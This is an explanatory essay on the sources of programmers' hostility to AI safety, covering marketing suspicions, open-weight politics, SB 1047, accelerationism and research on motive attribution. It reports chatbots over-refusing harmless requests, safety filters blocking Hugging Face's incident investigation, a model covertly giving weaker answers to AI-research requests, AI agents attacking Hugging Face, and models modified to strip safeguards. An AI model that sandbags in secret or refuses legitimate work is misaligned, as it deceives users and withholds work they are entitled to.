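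Alexander's remaining claim, that a plot would be stupid, has some support. Zvi reports a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. According to Mint, Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident could provoke a public backlash and stricter rules that would hurt its business. A company that frightens its customers' governments is taking a considerable risk. But talking about danger could still help a company in narrower ways. Imnimo suggested in the BBC thread that Altman had to take the risk seriously to recruit researchers, a motive that doesn't depend on what voters think.

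The better critics don't allege a deliberate plot, so the objection that such a plot would be stupid doesn't apply to them. Serazio and Seymour both accept that people who warn may be sincere. They claim that a sincere belief can also be good for business, and nothing in Amodei's early record contradicts this. Selection may also play a part. People who thought AI too dangerous for anyone to build did not start AI companies, so the believers who now run these companies are those whose fears were compatible with running one.

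Early sincerity also doesn't show that a company's present policy is disinterested. Amodei had no investors in 2013. In 2026, by Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. CBS News reports that the company also warns in the filing that new models may develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. An executive could fully believe that warning and still let the money influence how much caution seems right.

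### How much a motive should change a reader's mind

Even if critics proved that a company's warning was purely marketing, the warning could still be true, because the company's motives don't change what its models can do. Those motives matter when judging how much a listener can learn from the company's word.

Say that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real, and then a company warns about it. What matters is how likely the company would be to give the warning if the danger were real and if it were not. By Bayes' rule:

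new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. If a company would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning provides no information, and the reader's estimate stays at 10%. The company's motive is a reason to ignore the warning, but not a reason to think the danger less likely. Even if a commenter is right that a warning is "just marketing", it doesn't follow that there is nothing to worry about.

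A company's warning would be a reason to doubt the danger if companies were more likely to warn of unreal dangers than real ones. b00ty4breakfast argued something like this about Mythos, saying that a company with a really dangerous product would keep quiet. The idea has some precedent, since the tobacco industry played down a real danger. But it needs evidence about how AI companies behave, and they have disclosed real break-ins by their own agents as well as warned of hypothetical catastrophes.

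Readers who distrust the companies can also use evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' word, such as Bengio's opinion or METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A motive that discredits Altman's testimony is no reason to doubt either of these, although METR did need OpenAI's cooperation to investigate.

Critics can even distrust the companies more because the warnings might be right. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes this position, describing the companies as ruthless, leaving open whether AI will cause extinction, and asking why anyone is letting them have so much power over the future.

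## The view that safety measures restrict what programmers should be free to do

Many programmers dislike AI safety because its measures would let someone else decide what they may do with a computer. Examples include a licence for training models, a compulsory test before publication and a chatbot that declines requests. Unlike the complaints about marketing and regulatory capture, this objection applies even when the people making the rules are sincere and well informed.

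### Software that anyone may run

The free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman started in the 1980s, holds that people should be able to run a program for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. The Open Source Definition, a widely used standard for software licences since 1998, rules out any licence that forbids using the software in a particular field, and one of its examples is genetic research. An AI model published on condition that nobody uses it to design a virus isn't open source by this standard, though outsiders might think the condition reasonable.

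Distrust of gatekeepers is part of the same tradition. In *Hackers* (1984), the journalist Steven Levy listed mistrust of authority and support for decentralisation among early programmers' principles. Programmers also have practical reasons to favour openness, since openly published code now runs much of the internet. Nvidia, Meta and Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, were among the companies that used this history to defend open weights in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). Publishing a model also lets other people check claims about it, which they couldn't do with GPT-2 in 2019.

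People who hold this view often cite the dispute over encryption in the 1990s. US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. After Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad, prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. His supporters published the source code as a printed book, which people abroad could scan. In 1999 a panel of federal judges agreed with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that source code was speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000. By then companies had built deliberately weak encryption for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use it.

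The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites the PGP episode in arguing that regulators should focus on "conduct, not code". The comparison is a good reminder that governments struggle to stop people copying software, but it is less useful for judging the danger of AI. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and officials feared that they would be unable to read criminals' messages. With AI, there is also the concern that a system could break into a company by itself, which nobody expected of PGP.

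### How "safety" came to mean refusals

Many users first encountered AI safety as a chatbot that refused to answer. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the models sometimes refuse harmless ones that sound similar. A well-known test question is how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a set of 340 harmless prompts that includes "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?" According to research cited in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), such failures often happen because models generalise too far from a word or meaning, not because the user intends harm.

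Some programmers responded by making "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, which refuse much less. One of them, Eric Hartford, gives his reasons in *Uncensored Models*. "It's *my* computer, it should do what I want," he writes, comparing the model to his toaster, his car and his knife. He also argues that people who want to give a model their own rules need to start with one that doesn't already have somebody else's. His group, Cognitive Computations, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values, a play on the American right to bear arms. Besides making these arguments, Hartford is hostile to opponents, telling readers who are utterly against such models that they aren't very interesting or nuanced people.

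People who share these interests meet on r/LocalLLaMA. The subreddit is named after LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and that leaked soon afterwards. Members discuss how much memory models need, how fast they run and how often they refuse requests. Zhang and colleagues' toxicity figures don't cover this forum, but there is better evidence of interest in uncensored models. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face and found a growing number of models that people had adapted to bypass safeguards.

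Most chatbot refusals have little to do with loss of control over AI. Companies also use them to avoid lawsuits and embarrassing screenshots, and a researcher who studies whether an AI might resist shutdown may never have worked on them. But people call both kinds of work "safety", so users who resent the refusals could easily come to resent the researcher. This plausibly explains some of the hostility, though it would take a survey to show how much.

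Better training could remove part of the complaint. In safety training, a model typically learns from examples that contain a statement of refusal and an explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested training that left out the statement and kept the explanation. The resulting models were more willing to answer harmless prompts that sounded harmful, without a consistent loss of safety on tests designed to trick them. This would help someone who asks how to stop a Python process, but it wouldn't satisfy Hartford, who doesn't think his own software should be able to refuse his requests.

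### Hidden limits and blocked defenders

In June 2026, Anthropic angered even some people who usually take its side by placing a hidden restriction on the newly released Claude Fable 5, its first publicly available Mythos-class model. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the restriction was disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page document. When users asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, the model would give deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

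Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the restriction visible. Simon Willison welcomed this but thought Anthropic would do much better to drop the whole category of refusals (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

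Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected for a different reason. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging other people who tried, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. This objection holds even if recursive self-improvement is possible. Permission to use AI for AI research would then be extremely valuable, and people without it would have more reason to be angry.

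The attack on Hugging Face the following month gave critics another example. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

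Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online-education company Coursera, draws a broader conclusion in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as for help with clearly criminal acts. But he compares an AI model to a hammer, whose safety depends mainly on how people use it, and he accuses part of the AI safety field of stoking fear to get favourable regulation. The incident is good evidence that crude filters can hamper defenders, but weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers, since attackers can download GLM-5.2 too.

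### California's SB 1047

Two years earlier, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener had conflicted with the same values. In its final form, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. It also applied to versions of those models that someone had fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million.

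Developers of these models would have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to test for the risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They could not have made the model available to the public if that risk was unreasonable.

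Few open-source developers could spend $100 million on a model. Even Meta's largest open model that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, took only about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. But these developers build on models that large companies give away, and a company might stop releasing its models if it could be liable for what strangers did with them.

Ng attacked an earlier draft of the bill in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. It would have required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, which harms a model might cause, although leading researchers didn't know. He worried that a jury might decide years later that a developer's honest precautions had not been "reasonable". In an essay for Time, he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought legislators should regulate the blender rather than the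 motor. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), published by the research company Answer.AI, criticises the bill for never defining "release" and "deploy", since a developer can release a model by publishing its weights without deploying it in any product.

Supporters thought critics exaggerated the burden. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Zvi points out that a draft of the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which in law means taking suitable steps and falls well short of proof. Scott Alexander read the bill as letting developers publish a model freely once they had shown it was too weak to help make nuclear weapons. Bengio (2024) wrote that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was always good. He noted that cars and electrical appliances must already meet safety rules.

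The bill's sponsors also changed it considerably. The table combines Ng's descriptions with an early analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee and a later one by the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

| Objection | Earlier drafts | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to prison over a judgment call | Certification under penalty of perjury | A statement of compliance, without the criminal perjury provision |
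| An unelected body would have too much power | A new state division to oversee developers | Enforcement by the attorney general, plus a nine-member board to approve changes in the thresholds |
| The law could reach cheaper models | Some models covered for their expected performance, whatever they cost | Cost thresholds of $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning |

Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so those who published weights would not have had to shut down copies run by other people. Ng thought the amendments made the bill "less bad" but still objected to its vagueness, and he had a point about the drafting. Under the final definition, a lightly fine-tuned copy counted as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap modifications that worry safety advocates, although developers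 still had to assess the risks of later modifications in their safety plans.

His motor analogy is less convincing. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, but they didn't have to guarantee that nobody would misuse a model. Governments also regulate some general-purpose materials directly. Many countries restrict the sale of ammonium nitrate, which is mostly used as fertiliser, because people can make bombs with it. And a motor doesn't choose a series of steps by itself, whereas OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

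Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Open-source developers had wanted the veto, but his objection could justify regulating more of their work.

### Weights that nobody can take back

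The argument about open weights grew much bigger in the summer of 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that screening users was so difficult that the company took both offline. Anyone who had built a product on them could see why programmers distrust gatekeepers. Dawn also reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, so cheaper alternatives probably explain more of the decline than the order does.

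In July a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI and Google later signed the industry's open letter, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026).

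The safety side's main argument is that nobody can recall published weights. If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can add safeguards or switch it off. With an open model, people can remove the safeguards and keep their copies indefinitely. The open letter's signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. r/LocalLLaMA exists partly because Meta couldn't get LLaMA back after it leaked.

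Wrongly publishing a dangerous model is therefore harder to undo than wrongly delaying a harmless one. A government can allow the delayed model a year later, but a developer can do very little about the published one. This argument applies only to models that could do serious harm, however, and restrictions can also be hard to reverse if they leave a few companies in control. The signatories think that relying on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure, and that more people can find and fix problems in open ones.

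Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders, because a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years.

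The title of Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." This is unfair to Amodei's stated position, but the tests in his policy could still have that effect. If a model passes only when users can't remove its safeguards, every open model above some level of capability may fail. Critics can therefore believe that Amodei opposes a ban and still expect his policy to produce one.

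In September a bill to promote US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in the US Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed requiring government permission to develop or distribute certain advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that some violators could face 20 years in prison, and that the bill was still in committee. In November two Republican committee chairmen urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). On 2 December a software trade group again asked lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).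 People on r/LocalLLaMA who warn that somebody wants to criminalise their hobby are exaggerating about most safety proposals, but they can point to the Sanders-Casar bill.

### The case for going faster

Effective accelerationists go further than defenders of open source. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted on X as "Beff Jezos", helped start the movement in 2022. Its supporters describe life and civilisation as systems that grow by capturing more energy, and say markets and technology continue this process. They argue that no central planner can foresee the results, and that many competing AI developers are safer than one controlled by a government. They also argue that people will die if AI is delayed, because it could cure diseases.

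The physics doesn't justify the political conclusion. A forest fire also spreads by releasing energy, but that is no reason to let it burn. The fear of central control is more serious, and many programmers share it without accepting the rest of the argument.

Rough figures can test the argument that delaying AI leads to avoidable deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost, counting only people alive today, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8.2 billion). If AI could prevent only 1% of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.007 points. Accelerationists therefore need to believe that delay would do almost nothing to reduce the risk, or would increase it. Many do believe this, and evidence could change their minds.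 Evidence is less likely to sway people who, like the economist Robin Hanson, regard machines as our descendants and are willing to see them replace biological humans.

### One dial for all technology

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why intelligent people who usually argued well, such as the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, were making what he considered bizarrely poor arguments against AI risk. He suggested that they saw public debate as too crude for fine distinctions, so that society in effect had a single dial for progress, which turned housing, energy, science and AI up or down together. Anyone who believes this will take a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous AI as opposition to technology in general, and may care more about which way the dial turns than about whether each argument is sound.

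Zvi thought the theory was incomplete but partly true. He also said he would turn such a dial all the way up, despite the risk from AI, because a more prosperous society would probably make better decisions about it. His position is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety advocates are Luddites.

The theory explains some of the rhetoric well. In his Time essay, Ng warns of "irresponsible fear-mongering" that would stifle innovation, although the final bill covered only extremely expensive models. But he also supports laws against deepfake pornography and more investment in safety research, so he evidently doesn't oppose all regulation or safety work. The open letter's signatories likewise accept protections against demonstrated harms. Even Andreessen doesn't fit the theory neatly, since he opposed plans for denser housing in his wealthy town in 2022.

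Zvi's explanation also attributes motives to his opponents. He infers that they don't mean their arguments literally, but they may simply find those arguments convincing. To test his theory, researchers could ask people about restrictions on housing, nuclear power and AI, and see whether their answers correlate after controlling for beliefs about AI risk. They could also test whether safety advocates get a friendlier reception when they begin by praising other technologies.

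### What agreement about AGI would leave unresolved

If new evidence convinced everyone that AGI was five years away and might escape human control, Ng could no longer dismiss the harms as hypothetical, and accelerationists would find it harder to claim that caution has no benefit. Some open-source developers would probably accept limits on the most powerful models. But Howard's objection would become stronger, because control of AI research would be worth far more to whoever had it. Programmers who distrust licensing bodies would also have more to fear from a corrupt or incompetent one.

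If the evidence instead showed that AGI was impossible, the case for preventing loss of control would fail, but the quarrel would continue. Governments would want some control over ordinary AI models because these can help people break into computers, and Hartford would still want his computer to obey him.

Evidence about AGI would therefore not remove the hostility that comes from the conflict over who may run, change and publish powerful software, and who has the authority to stop them. Evidence can show how likely a dangerous release is, or how often regulators protect established companies. But people who agree on both can still disagree about whether they would rather risk an irreversible accident or permanent control by a gatekeeper.

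## The view that critics are protecting themselves, and why each side suspects the other's motives

Safety advocates, for their part, suspect that many critics reject their warnings because accepting the danger would mean losing something, perhaps a well-paid career, their pride in their work or the respect of their friends.

### What critics might have to lose

A programmer might spend twenty years learning a skill that pays well because it is scarce. If a language model can do much of the work, the programmer has to worry about paying the mortgage and about whether those years were well spent. It is more comfortable to focus on the model's mistakes, such as calling a function that doesn't exist. Anyone who concludes from such mistakes that AI is useless will find warnings about superhuman AI absurd.

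In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, users used the term "capability denial" for refusing to accept what AI can already do. The user who started the discussion thought that people who dislike AI come to deny its abilities and then dismiss the risk of extinction, because a machine they believe can't filter email doesn't seem like a threat to humanity.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggested that people might struggle to feel good about themselves if computers were about to surpass them, and that some would therefore reject information about superintelligence even if it was true. Programmers may feel this threat more than most, since many take pride in being clever.

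People who build AI have a different reason to ignore its risks. Yampolskiy thinks that anyone whose salary, reputation and shares depend on unobstructed AI development will struggle to accept that the product may be unsafe. He compares the industry with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were harmless. He also says that some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they worried it would affect funding for AI research. This suggests that some researchers did consider how a warning would affect their field's funding, but they may have wanted it kept quiet even if they believed it.

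Dismissing the danger can also show which group a person belongs to. The LessWrong users listed put-downs that kept appearing on Reddit, such as "stochastic parrot" and "a regurgitation machine". Posting one takes seconds and shows other readers that the writer hasn't fallen for the companies' hype. One user noticed that people who hate AI often treat any claim about its abilities as an advertisement. Among these people, admitting that a model does something well can look like changing sides.

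### Yampolskiy's sceptics

Yampolskiy sorted sceptics into six types. He published the list in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it describes an earlier stage of the argument.

| Type of sceptic | Yampolskiy's explanation |
|---|---|
| Non-experts | They comment without training in the subject. His examples include psychologists and web developers. |
| Wrong experts | They know a branch of AI well but not AI safety. |
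| Professional sceptics | They belong to organisations that question everything. |
| People ignorant of the literature | They have not read the main books and surveys. |
| Sceptics of a straw man | They know only weak versions of the argument, or rebut one route to disaster and stop there. |
| People with a conflict of interest or bias | Their income, status or self-worth depends on AI being safe or unimpressive. |

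Only people of the last type are protecting themselves. Most of the others lack some piece of knowledge, and the list omits people who know the argument well and still find it unconvincing, such as Barnett and colleagues. But Yampolskiy writes that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Anyone who believes this has to conclude that an informed critic is either less sharp than they seem or biased.

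He defines denial as unwarranted doubt about the scientific consensus on AI risk, which he elsewhere describes as the consensus of the AI safety community. Agreement within that community is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people tend to join it when they already think the danger is serious. His distinction between denial and scepticism is more useful. He uses "denial" for rejecting the risks of existing systems, but prefers "scepticism" for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test those systems yet.

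Yampolskiy also collected insults, including "luddite", "crypto-religious" and "nerd Apocalypse". Programmers were already using this vocabulary when AI could barely write a working program, and Cegłowski gave his talk to web developers in 2016. The mockery therefore cannot have started because programmers feared losing their jobs to a language model, though that fear might explain some of its later growth.

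### The comparison with climate denial

The historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compares people who dismiss AI with people who denied climate change. Climate deniers first said that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that the warming wouldn't be so bad. In his account, AI sceptics first called AI "autocomplete", then said that models could mimic but never reason, then that no serious business was using AI, and then that it was all a financial bubble.

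Bregman contrasts these retreats with METR's measurements, in which AI went from completing programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, in 2022, to tasks that take 12 hours, in 2026. He doesn't mention that these figures are for tasks a model completes only half the time, but the rise is still enormous.

His best example of wishful reading is a widely shared statistic that 95% of companies' AI pilots produced no measurable return. The podcaster Rob Wiblin pointed out that the 95% included the roughly 80% of companies that had never run a pilot. Out of every 100 companies, about 20 ran a pilot and 5 succeeded, so about a quarter of those that tried succeeded. Many people who repeated the 95% figure evidently either wanted it to be true or were careless, as people often are with statistics they have no stake in.

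The comparison with climate denial has several weaknesses. Critics can seem to keep changing their objections when different people are making different ones, and a person who replaces a refuted objection with a better one is learning. Scientists can also measure past warming, whereas extinction from AI is still a prediction. "Denial" is therefore a fair word for insisting that current models can't program, but a poor one for doubting that future models will kill everyone.

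Bregman is also writing about progressives, journalists and academics, not programmers, and he uses the word "denial" more broadly than most safety advocates would like. He rejects a moratorium on AI and describes refusing to engage with the technology as the left's version of climate denial. By that standard, some people who want to pause AI because they fear it would also count as deniers.

### Testing the theory

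The main difficulty with the theory that critics are protecting themselves is that a programmer who fears being replaced by AI must think it is capable. People can half-believe something and push the thought away, so a programmer could have this fear and still deny that AI is capable. But anyone who makes this accusation needs some sign of the fear other than the denial itself.

Financial self-interest should make programmers who fear for their jobs sympathetic to the safety side, because a pause in AI development would protect their salaries. Under this theory, only pride gives them a reason to laugh at the warnings. People who build AI have the opposite financial interest. They need investors and customers to believe that it is powerful, so they have no reason to call it autocomplete, though they do have a reason to call it safe.

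Many critics on technical forums build AI for a living, but many of the people who issue the warnings do too, or used to. LeCun's calm fits Yampolskiy's account of conflicts of interest. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei also made their careers in AI, yet all three say it could be catastrophic. Critics attribute Amodei's alarm to the same financial interest that is supposed to explain other people's calm. If owning shares in an AI company can explain either opinion, it isn't much help in working out why a particular person holds theirs.

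More ordinary explanations may account for critics' dismissiveness equally well. One LessWrong user described technically minded friends who dismissed AI. Some of them associated it with cryptocurrency scams or had seen too much bad machine-written text. Others tried a model now and then, remembered the worst of about five results, and relied on that memory for a year. The only thing that occasionally changed their minds was using a good programming tool such as Claude Code. If they had been protecting their careers, a tool that did their job well should have made them more defensive. This is an anecdote about one group of friends, but the user had watched people change their minds.

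Another user thought that programmers should find current models more impressive than other people do, because introductory courses teach them that computers have no common sense and can't understand informal language. They would therefore know how much has changed. The user who started the discussion was mostly worried about denial among the general public and expected it mainly from people who knew little about AI.

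That user also looked for polls on capability denial and found none. Asking programmers only whether AI threatened their jobs would not help much, because a programmer in denial and one with good technical reasons would both answer no. Researchers would have to ask the same people about their job security, how much they use AI and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Asking again after some had been laid off or had moved into AI work would help show whether their opinions had changed with their interests. The technical workers in METR's 2026 survey thought AI made them more productive, so they were not denying its usefulness. Self-protection probably explains some dismissive comments, but nobody has shown that it explains many.

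### The same suspicion from both sides

Critics and advocates suspect each other of similar motives. Both point to share ownership, which critics say leads AI executives to warn of disaster and advocates say leads AI developers to ignore it. Critics also think that believing in an apocalypse makes people feel important, while advocates think that mocking the idea makes people feel safe. DennisP, for example, called the marketing theory "cope" in the BBC thread.

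In the LessWrong discussion, the opening post compared denying AI capabilities to believing the earth is flat, a belief it attributed partly to the pleasure of having secret knowledge. A reader replied that this better described how the rationalist community looks to outsiders, as a small group with an extreme belief that spends most of its time producing evidence for it.

Both sides can arrive at such theories honestly. Psychologists use the term naive realism for the conviction that one sees the world as it is. Someone with this conviction expects reasonable people with the same information to agree. When others disagree, the obvious explanation is that they are uninformed or biased.

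### How people overestimate self-interest

In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood for free, whether they would do it for $15, and how many of their peers they thought would agree. The blog Experimental History gives the results in *Startling differences between humans*.

| | For free | For $15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would give blood | 63% | 73% | 10 points |
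| Estimated for their peers | 32% | 62% | 30 points |

The students thought the money would make three times as much difference to other people as it seemed to make to them, and the difference in their own answers wasn't statistically significant. But the question was hypothetical, and only about 3% of people donate blood, so the estimate of 32% may have been closer to what the students would really have done than their own promises were. This still doesn't support their belief in the power of money, because a review of real payment schemes found no conclusive effect on donations.

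The original study was small, but Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated it with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. Participants again overestimated the effect of payment, by 0.59 and 0.57 standard deviations, which psychologists consider moderate.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated a study of opinions, which is more relevant to arguments about AI. They asked people for their opinions on smoking policies and had them guess the opinions of smokers and non-smokers. Participants overestimated how much being a smoker affected these opinions, by 0.75 standard deviations in one country and 0.84 in the other. Someone who assumes that a programmer's job determines their opinion of AI safety could be making the same mistake.

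People may lead others to overestimate their self-interest by how they talk about themselves. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argues that Western cultures teach that self-interest is a strong motive and ought to be. People therefore speak and act as if they cared about material gain more than they do. A developer who opposes a licensing law on principle might instead say that it would ruin their business, since that sounds more hard-headed. A reader would then count the comment as another case of self-interest.

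### What people think of their opponents

Disagreement makes people judge each other's motives more harshly. In a study published in 2005, Glenn Reeder, a psychologist at Illinois State University, and his colleagues asked Americans about the Iraq war. *None Evil or All Evil?* recounts that people on both sides thought those who agreed with them acted on principle and those who disagreed acted out of narrow self-interest. According to the summary quoted in *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?*, the researchers found the same bias on other issues, such as abortion and gay marriage, but mainly among people highly involved in the issue. People who comment on AI risk are presumably more involved than those who only read the comments, so the bias may be especially strong on forums.

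*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) examines whether people in bitter conflicts think each side acts out of love for its own members or hatred of the other side. In the first experiment, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated either their own party or the opposing one, assigned at random, on a scale from 1 to 7. People rated their own party higher on love (4.47) than on hate (3.63). They rated the opposing party at 3.53 on love and 4.56 on hate, almost the reverse. Only 19% of the sample was Republican, so this is mainly a finding about Democrats, though the results didn't differ much by party.

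They found the same pattern among 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians, who rated each side's love and hate on a four-point scale when asked about support for violence across the Gaza border. Israelis rated their own side higher on love (3.10) than hate (2.30), and rated Palestinians higher on hate (3.27) than love (2.23). Palestinians rated their own love and hate nearly equally (3.34 and 3.29), but rated Israelis much higher on hate (3.45) than love (2.77).

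In a separate sample of 498 Israelis, those with a stronger tendency to see Palestinians as hateful were less willing to negotiate and more inclined to think that Palestinians could never change. The correlation with willingness to negotiate was −0.23, so the tendency accounted for only about 5% of the differences in willingness.

In the last experiment, the researchers tried to reduce the bias among 331 Democrats and Republicans. They offered some of them money for judging the opposing party's motives accurately and offered the others nothing.

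| Ratings of the opposing party | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 3.89 | 5.27 |
| Payment for accuracy | 4.70 | 4.35 |

The offer reversed the pattern. People who were trying to be accurate thought their opponents acted out of love slightly more than hate. They were also more optimistic about reaching an agreement, at 3.52 compared with 3.14. But their kinder opinion of the other side didn't make them significantly more willing to negotiate. Some participants may have written what they thought the researchers would count as correct, without believing it.

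Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency rather than an error. People may overrate their own side's motives as much as they underrate the other side's. The experiments show that opposing groups give incompatible accounts of each other's motives, but not which account is closer to the truth.

A sense of threat seems to matter too. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, which followed up these experiments, describes two studies in which people who felt more threatened by another group rated its motives more negatively, while their ratings of their own group stayed the same. In the argument about AI, people on one side fear for everyone's lives, and those on the other fear for their work or their freedom to publish software.

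People can suspect bad motives even without a conflict. In the first experiment in *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, 323 participants read fictional stories about characters with several possible motives. They expected the characters to act on the worst one, and to behave worse than the participants themselves would want to.

### What a conflict of interest does to a claim

Readers also respond to accusations about motives, which gives commenters a reason to make them. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018), 439 students read a series of scientific claims, some followed by a sentence criticising either the research or the scientist. For example, after a claim that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers, students might read that the study had no control group, that the scientist had been a paid consultant to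 the manufacturer for over eight years, or that colleagues considered him sloppy.

The students rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The researchers compared these ratings with the average rating for the same claim without criticism. They then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults. The table gives the average loss of support in points.

| What participants read | Students | Adults |
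|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist invented data for this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist invented data for an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four criticisms did about equal damage, with no statistically significant differences between them. Telling readers that a scientist took money was therefore about as effective as telling them that the study was badly flawed. The last two criticisms, which attacked the scientist's competence, had no reliable effect.

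If readers of technical forums react as the study's participants did, saying "he owns shares" will damage a warning as much as pointing out a real error in its reasoning. Calling the speaker incompetent would do less damage. But Barnes and colleagues deliberately chose topics that participants knew nothing about and presented every criticism as a fact. Hacker News readers already have opinions about AI, and another user will probably dispute the accusation within minutes. Technical readers may also care more about methods. The researchers mention an earlier study in which the quality of a researcher's methods affected credibility much more than the source of funding did, and suggest that this may be because scientists judge such things differently from laypeople.

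### From war and politics to AI

None of these experiments was about AI. The general tendency probably applies to arguments about AI too, because researchers found versions of it in settings as different as a war, a smoking policy and a short story. The findings about love and hate apply less well. Commenters accuse safety advocates of greed, vanity or delusion, which Waytz and colleagues didn't ask about, and few accuse them of hating programmers.

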